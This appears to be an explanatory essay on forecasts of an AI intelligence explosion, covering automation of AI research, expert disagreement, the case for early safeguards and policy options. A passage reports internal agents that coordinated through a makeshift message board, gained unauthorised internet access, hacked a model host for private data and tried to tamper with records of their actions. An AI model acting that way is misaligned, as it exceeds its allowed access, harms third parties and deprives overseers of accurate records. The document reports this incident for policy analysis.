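The main reason for the change was mathematics. In 2023 AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 it had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous open questions, in 88 hours. Ord objects that AI has shown very little ability to ask powerful questions or open up new fields. Patel replies that this matters less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas AI companies mostly want methods that work, so a system that works through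 well-defined problems would be more valuable to them. This is a reasonable argument that much of AI research will be automated early. However, progress in mathematics provides little evidence about whether the gains would then compound, because proving a theorem does not improve the system that proved it.

Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more capable than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. In Patel's discussion with them, Kokotajlo says that AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027. Erdil's median for "full automation" is 2040, though this may refer to all human work, not only AI research. Erdil expects that AI in 2027 will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

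### Interviews with AI researchers

Forecasters are a small group who know one another's work, so it is useful to compare their views with those of researchers in general. In March 2026, Field and colleagues published interviews with 25 people, including 11 current or former researchers at leading AI companies and nine academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

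Most participants expected AI to progress from coding assistants to systems that run whole research projects, but they disagreed about how long this would take. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Fifteen participants distinguished carrying out research from having good ideas, and they often expected having good ideas to be harder to automate. Participants raised technical doubts about explosive growth in 16 interviews, citing limited computing power in 11 and limited data in five.

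The study doesn't give a median date, but one company researcher described a way to estimate one. If time horizons doubled every four months, five more doublings would bring them to 40 hours, which would put the date in spring 2027. On that schedule, the horizon would have been about five hours in April 2026, but the best model had reached at least 16 hours by then.

The interviews are weaker evidence about returns than about automation. Field and colleagues defined an intelligence explosion for participants as AI building better AI, "faster and better than the last time, resulting in exponential growth". Exponential growth requires an r of only 1, so a participant could accept the idea without expecting the growth rate to rise. The interviews also took place more than a year before METR's study of Anthropic.

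### Whether the dispute is about returns or automation

Erdil thinks he and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the software-driven intelligence explosion, and so about returns on a fixed stock of chips. Their overall probabilities are not enough to confirm this, because each combines the chance of early automation with the chance that an explosion follows. Kokotajlo's figure could come from a 75% chance of automation before 2029 and a 70% chance of an explosion after it. Erdil's 20% could come from the same chance of automation and a 27% chance of an explosion. But it could also come from a 30% chance of automation and a 67% chance of an explosion, in which case they would disagree mostly about when automation will happen. The second reading fits better if Erdil's 2040 refers to AI research.

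| Forecaster | Automation of AI research | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 | Probably a large acceleration |
| Lifland and colleagues | Likely in 2027 | 35–65% chance of AI better than top experts before 2028 |
| Patel | Within a couple of years | AI equal to top experts in every field by 2030 |
| Chan and colleagues | Months-long projects by mid-2028 | An explosion is possible, with no date |
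| METR | 99% in 2032 | Not modelled |
| Erdil | 2040, if the phrase refers to AI research | 10–20% chance of an explosion within three years |

Across the wider group, most of the spread in dates and most of the revisions come from the middle column. Patel, Kokotajlo and Lifland all moved their dates forward in 2026 because AI was doing more research than they had expected, and none of them cited a new estimate of r. Davidson's older forecasting model gave 2040 when it first appeared, but with newer figures for chips and algorithms it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s. Popular accounts have the same emphasis. *The five most important debates in AI right now* (Lee and Thompson, 2026) lists four conditions for self-improving AI to be near, and all four concern how well AI can do engineers' work.

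A few people disagree mainly about the second part of the wait. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects AI to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large groups of chips. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but won't make the models dramatically different in nature. This resembles the example's case of early automation with fading returns, except that Lambert expects AI to automate engineering and not necessarily the choice of ideas.

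A gradual transition to superintelligence can still end soon if it is already well under way. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in his essay *Takeoff speeds* that the transition would be slow. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano now sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will arrive within a year if nobody slows down.

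## Whether the risk deserves attention now

When to start preparing for superintelligence depends on how long useful precautions take as well as on when the danger arrives, so a distant forecast does not by itself justify waiting. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2040 and thinks good safeguards need 15 years should have started in 2025. Someone who expects it in 2028 but thinks safeguards need only six months could reasonably wait a while.

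### The case for waiting

The best-known argument for waiting comes from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu. In Splinter's 2015 interview *The case against killer robots*, Ng saw no realistic path from the AI of the time to machines that could wipe out humanity, and compared the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars. Ng later told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that hype about evil robots was covering up the more serious issue of lost jobs. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that Ng expected advanced robots to replace workers.

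In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, tried to support the case for waiting by asking fellows of a leading AI association when they expected superintelligence. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, 80 fellows replied, 41% of those he asked. None expected it within 10 years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% in more than 25 years, and 25% never. Etzioni called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts consider AI a threat.

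That conclusion doesn't follow, because the survey asked about dates and not about danger. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. Dafoe and Russell reply in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the same reasoning would justify ignoring climate change. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* did ask about danger, and the median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would be extremely bad overall. Nearly half wanted more safety research, and only 11% thought safety already had too much priority.

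A more practical reason to wait is that rules written before people understand a technology may be the wrong ones. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They oppose policies that limit who can build or obtain powerful AI, such as licences and bans on freely downloadable models. They argue that such policies would leave fewer companies in the market, so a flaw in one popular model could affect everything built on it, much as computer worms exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

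Narayanan and Kapoor prefer the way US regulators handled self-driving cars. While companies tested their vehicles, several agencies gathered evidence, set standards and could revoke licences. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind Waymo, which had been more cautious. But self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, which gave regulators time to learn, whereas an intelligence explosion might give them only months.

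### Russell's reply

Russell answers Ng in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019). He argues that if astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because nobody could know in advance how long a solution would take. He also considers the Mars comparison misleading, because people are spending enormous sums to make AI more capable but are not trying to move billions of humans to Mars. He suggests that a closer comparison is a plan to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe.

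Confident predictions that a technology is far away have also failed before. Dafoe and Russell recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of extracting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933. Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

The asteroid comparison is also imperfect, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path and know roughly what they need to deflect, whereas in 2019 nobody knew what kind of system a superintelligence would be. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have considered how to prepare for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity. Early preparation is therefore more likely to help if it doesn't depend on the details of the technology.

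Ng's argument has held up worst. Leading AI companies are now trying to automate AI research, and their systems already do a substantial part of it. Ng also told Stanford that AI had no clear path to becoming sentient, but Dafoe and Russell note that the danger does not require consciousness. Ng's concern about jobs remains reasonable, but it has not fully come true. Narayanan observes in a September 2026 note that AI writes nearly all the code at many companies, but that they still need software engineers.

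All 80 respondents to Etzioni's survey expected ten years to pass without superintelligence, and they were right. The conclusion he drew from the survey has held up less well, because 25 years from the survey is 2041, and most of the forecasts in the previous section fall before then.

Russell's main point looks stronger now than it did during his exchange with Etzioni. Ten years later, Chan and colleagues still describe the reliable use of AI to oversee other AI as an unsolved problem, which suggests that some safeguards do take a long time. Russell also says in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) that the danger "feels quite a lot closer" than it did four years earlier.

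The warning about premature rules has also held up. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover AI that companies use internally for research or do not specify what companies must measure. An intelligence explosion would begin in this internal research, so the early rules partly miss the risk.

### What a fast explosion would add to the danger

Chan and his 21 co-authors work at universities, research organisations and AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They expect an intelligence explosion to bring some benefits, such as new medical treatments, years or decades sooner. They also describe three ways it would make advanced AI more dangerous.

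The most direct risk of an intelligence explosion is that society would have less time to adapt. If AI progressed at ten times today's pace, a law that took two years to pass would come into force after 20 years' worth of progress. The problem is worst where AI speeds up a threat more than the defence against it. AI might help design both viruses and vaccines, for example, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. Computer security may be less lopsided, because AI can speed up both attack and defence.

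Automated research would also weaken human oversight. People who no longer do the research have fewer chances to notice problems and may lose the expertise to fix them. An AI system with harmful aims could then pass those aims on to the successors it helps build.

An incident in 2026 shows how AI systems can escape supervision even without an explosion. OpenAI gave about 1,200 internal AI agents computer security tests that each agent was supposed to complete alone. The agents set up a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI had been training models with access to a shared message board for months and discovered this only after the hack. If a company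 can miss such behaviour for months at today's pace of progress, it could miss much more during an explosion.

An intelligence explosion could also concentrate power. Governments, companies and courts can restrain one another only while none of them can vastly outthink the rest. An explosion could turn a country's small lead in military technology into a decisive one, and rivals who feared this might attack first. Within a country, leaders who automated the work of officials and soldiers would need fewer people's cooperation to seize power.

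Chan and colleagues also give reasons why the danger could be smaller:

- AI might surpass people only in narrow fields at first, which would give society more time.
- Even superhuman AI might not speed up other technologies much, because experiments, supply chains and regulatory approval take time.
- AI could speed up safety research and help governments respond.
- Other companies and countries could catch up quickly enough to prevent one of them from dominating.
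- Some advances could favour defenders over attackers.

The argument about catching up weakens as progress speeds up. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that freely available models lag the best private ones by about four months. If progress were ten times faster, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. The lag might shrink during an intelligence explosion, but it might also grow if companies kept their best systems to themselves.

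The hope that AI will help with safety could also be an argument for waiting, since future systems might solve in a week what would take people years. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) accept that some problems can wait for a trustworthy superintelligence, but not those that arise before such a system exists or that can only be dealt with early. Making the system trustworthy is the clearest example of a problem that cannot wait. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano hopes that AI systems will work out how to control superintelligence during the explosion, but he gives no single current approach more than a 50% chance of success.

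### Advice that does not depend on an explosion

Noah Smith questions whether the debate about an explosion is the right one to have. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he reports that almost every discussion of AI safety he encounters is about how near recursive self-improvement is and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. His own main concern is the use of AI to create deadly diseases. In *AI biosecurity* (Smith and Naam, 2026), he calls this the most pressing issue facing humanity. People with AI could deliberately exploit the weaknesses in the body that natural viruses exploit by accident, and Smith thinks plenty of people would be willing to try.

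The danger that someone will use AI to design a pathogen requires only AI good enough to help, whatever the returns to AI research. Naam, who doubts that an explosion is coming, discusses this danger with Smith as a serious threat. Returns to research still affect how urgent the threat is, because an explosion could bring dangerous abilities years earlier while vaccines took as long as ever to make. To answer the question in Smith's title, an explosion therefore matters more for how fast to respond than for whether to respond.

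Narayanan and Kapoor give different advice because they think AI's effects will take decades to unfold. In their view, benefits and risks come mainly from the use of AI, and people and organisations change slowly, so faster AI research would not remove the delays. Factories had electric motors for nearly 40 years before productivity rose much, because owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs around them. In August 2024, 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

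If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, inequality, job losses, surveillance and damage to democracy deserve more attention than a sudden catastrophe. They recommend building resilience, which is society's ability to withstand many kinds of shocks. Their "no regret" policies include early warning systems, more technical expertise in government, whistleblower protection and rules requiring companies to disclose risks. They would also encourage open models and competition, but admit that this could make a superintelligence harder to control.

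Slow adoption is a strong reason to doubt that the whole economy would change overnight, but it offers less protection against dangers that arise inside an AI company. The agents that hacked Hugging Face were internal systems being tested, so the harm did not depend on public adoption. AI companies are also among the fastest adopters of their own products, as Anthropic's growing use of AI in research shows.

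The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the advice as well as the forecast. It rejects the idea that governments can give some risks low priority by labeling them speculative, or put off preparing for risks that aren't immediate. But the two camps disagree less about oversight than about superintelligence. Narayanan doesn't expect an explosion soon, yet he considers human involvement in research essential for keeping control. He suggests that governments regulate AI research that runs without people, which he considers a better target than the amount of computing power a company uses. He also quotes a statement by OpenAI that it should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until it can do so safely.

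### Comparing early and late preparation

An example with invented numbers shows how the case for preparing early depends on the probability of an explosion, the lead time of safeguards and the cost of early preparation. A government can spend 1 unit of money on safeguards that would prevent 20 units of harm from an explosion if they are ready in time. It can start building them now, at least three years before any explosion, or wait for a clear warning that comes one year before.

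If p is the probability of an explosion, the expected gain from starting now is 20 × p − 1. A government that waits pays only if the warning comes, so its expected gain is (20 − 1) × p if it can finish in time. If it can't, it spends nothing and gains nothing.

| Probability of an explosion | Start now | Wait, if safeguards take six months | Wait, if safeguards take three years |
|---|---|---|---|
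| 2% | −0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 10% | 1 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 50% | 9 | 9.5 | 0 |

If safeguards take six months, waiting is better at every probability in the table. If they take three years, starting now is better whenever the probability is above 5% (1 ÷ 20). Even a low probability can therefore justify an early start on cheap preparations that take years, but quick ones can wait even when the probability is high.

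The answer changes if premature rules impose a larger burden. If early safeguards also delayed useful AI, bringing their total burden to 5 units, they would be worth having only if the probability of an explosion exceeded 25%. If they were badly designed too and prevented only 4 units of harm, they would not be worth having even if an explosion were certain. Someone who puts the probability at 15% and someone who puts it at 60% should therefore both support safeguards that don't delay useful AI, but they have good reason to disagree about well-designed safeguards that do.

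An early explosion makes slow safeguards less useful, because they might not be ready in time even if work began today. Suppose the total probability of an explosion is 50%, but 30 percentage points of it fall within the next three years. Safeguards that take three years can then help only with the remaining 20 points, so the gain from starting them now drops from 9 to 3. People who expect an explosion very soon should prioritize measures that take months, such as reporting rules.

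Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations of this kind for AI policy. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but there are no past intelligence explosions, and experts' guesses often differ by a factor of ten or more. How much harm a policy would prevent is just as uncertain, and some policies might increase the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor would choose policies that help, or at least do no damage, even if their own assumptions turn out to be wrong. Their argument is a good reason not to take the 5% threshold literally. But a government that waits is also relying on a guess, either that an explosion is very unlikely or that a warning will come early enough.

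### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's statements suggest that real warnings may not be clear. On 2 November 2026, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic said it might soon meet the threshold in its safety policy, which is a doubling of the pace of progress driven by AI. Yang (2026) reports on the Chinese news site DoNews that the company had not yet found that any current model exceeded this threshold. Anthropic also said it had no plan for safely letting its Claude models design and build their successors without substantial human oversight, even if this became technically possible.

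Eight days later, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company based this decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A document dated the day before said that the company's newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the document assessed a single model, while the company's decision concerned its future research.

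Crossing the threshold doesn't mean that an explosion has begun, because feedback too weak to sustain itself can also double the pace. But a company with far better data than any government could not identify a clear moment when the threshold was crossed. A government that waits for an unmistakable sign may therefore get less than the year of warning in the example.

Recognising a warning also does not guarantee that anyone will slow down. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve AI more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. Chan and Huamani report that METR was then partway through the assessment that found Anthropic moving about twice as fast as before. A company that slows down alone risks losing customers and staff to its rivals, which is a reason to consider rules that bind every company.

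### What governments could do now

Chan and colleagues want governments to find out how far companies have automated AI research, develop ways to control an intelligence explosion, and prepare society for its effects. They don't rank their proposals by cost, but the example suggests that the order should depend partly on what each proposal costs and how useful it would be if no explosion happened. The last two columns of the table are rough judgements.

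| Proposal | Useful without an explosion? | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Companies report how much research AI does and how fast AI improves | Yes | Exposure of trade secrets |
| Independent auditors work inside leading companies | Yes | Shortage of qualified auditors |
| Defences against AI-designed diseases, and emergency plans | Yes | Public money |
| Automated research takes place on isolated networks | Partly | Slower research |
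| International agreements to slow progress if necessary | Partly | Cheating that others cannot detect |
| A speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities | Much less | Delayed benefits and abuse by governments |

The first three proposals closely resemble the policies that Narayanan and Kapoor support. Reporting is especially useful because it would also reduce uncertainty about returns to research. Chan and colleagues would apply the strictest requirements to companies whose AI is best at AI research. They compare embedded auditors to the inspectors the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at power plants.

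A speed limit is much harder to justify unless an explosion is fairly likely. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that slowing progress has downsides, and warn that a government could use badly designed rules to hold back every company except one it favours. Christiano, who thinks superintelligence could be a year away, goes further, arguing that companies should pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

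Governments can prepare for a speed limit on AI development without imposing one. To enforce an international limit, countries would need ways to check what happens in one another's data centres, and Chan and colleagues want them to develop these tools in advance. The tools would cost far less than the limit itself, and countries that waited for a warning might not have time to build them.
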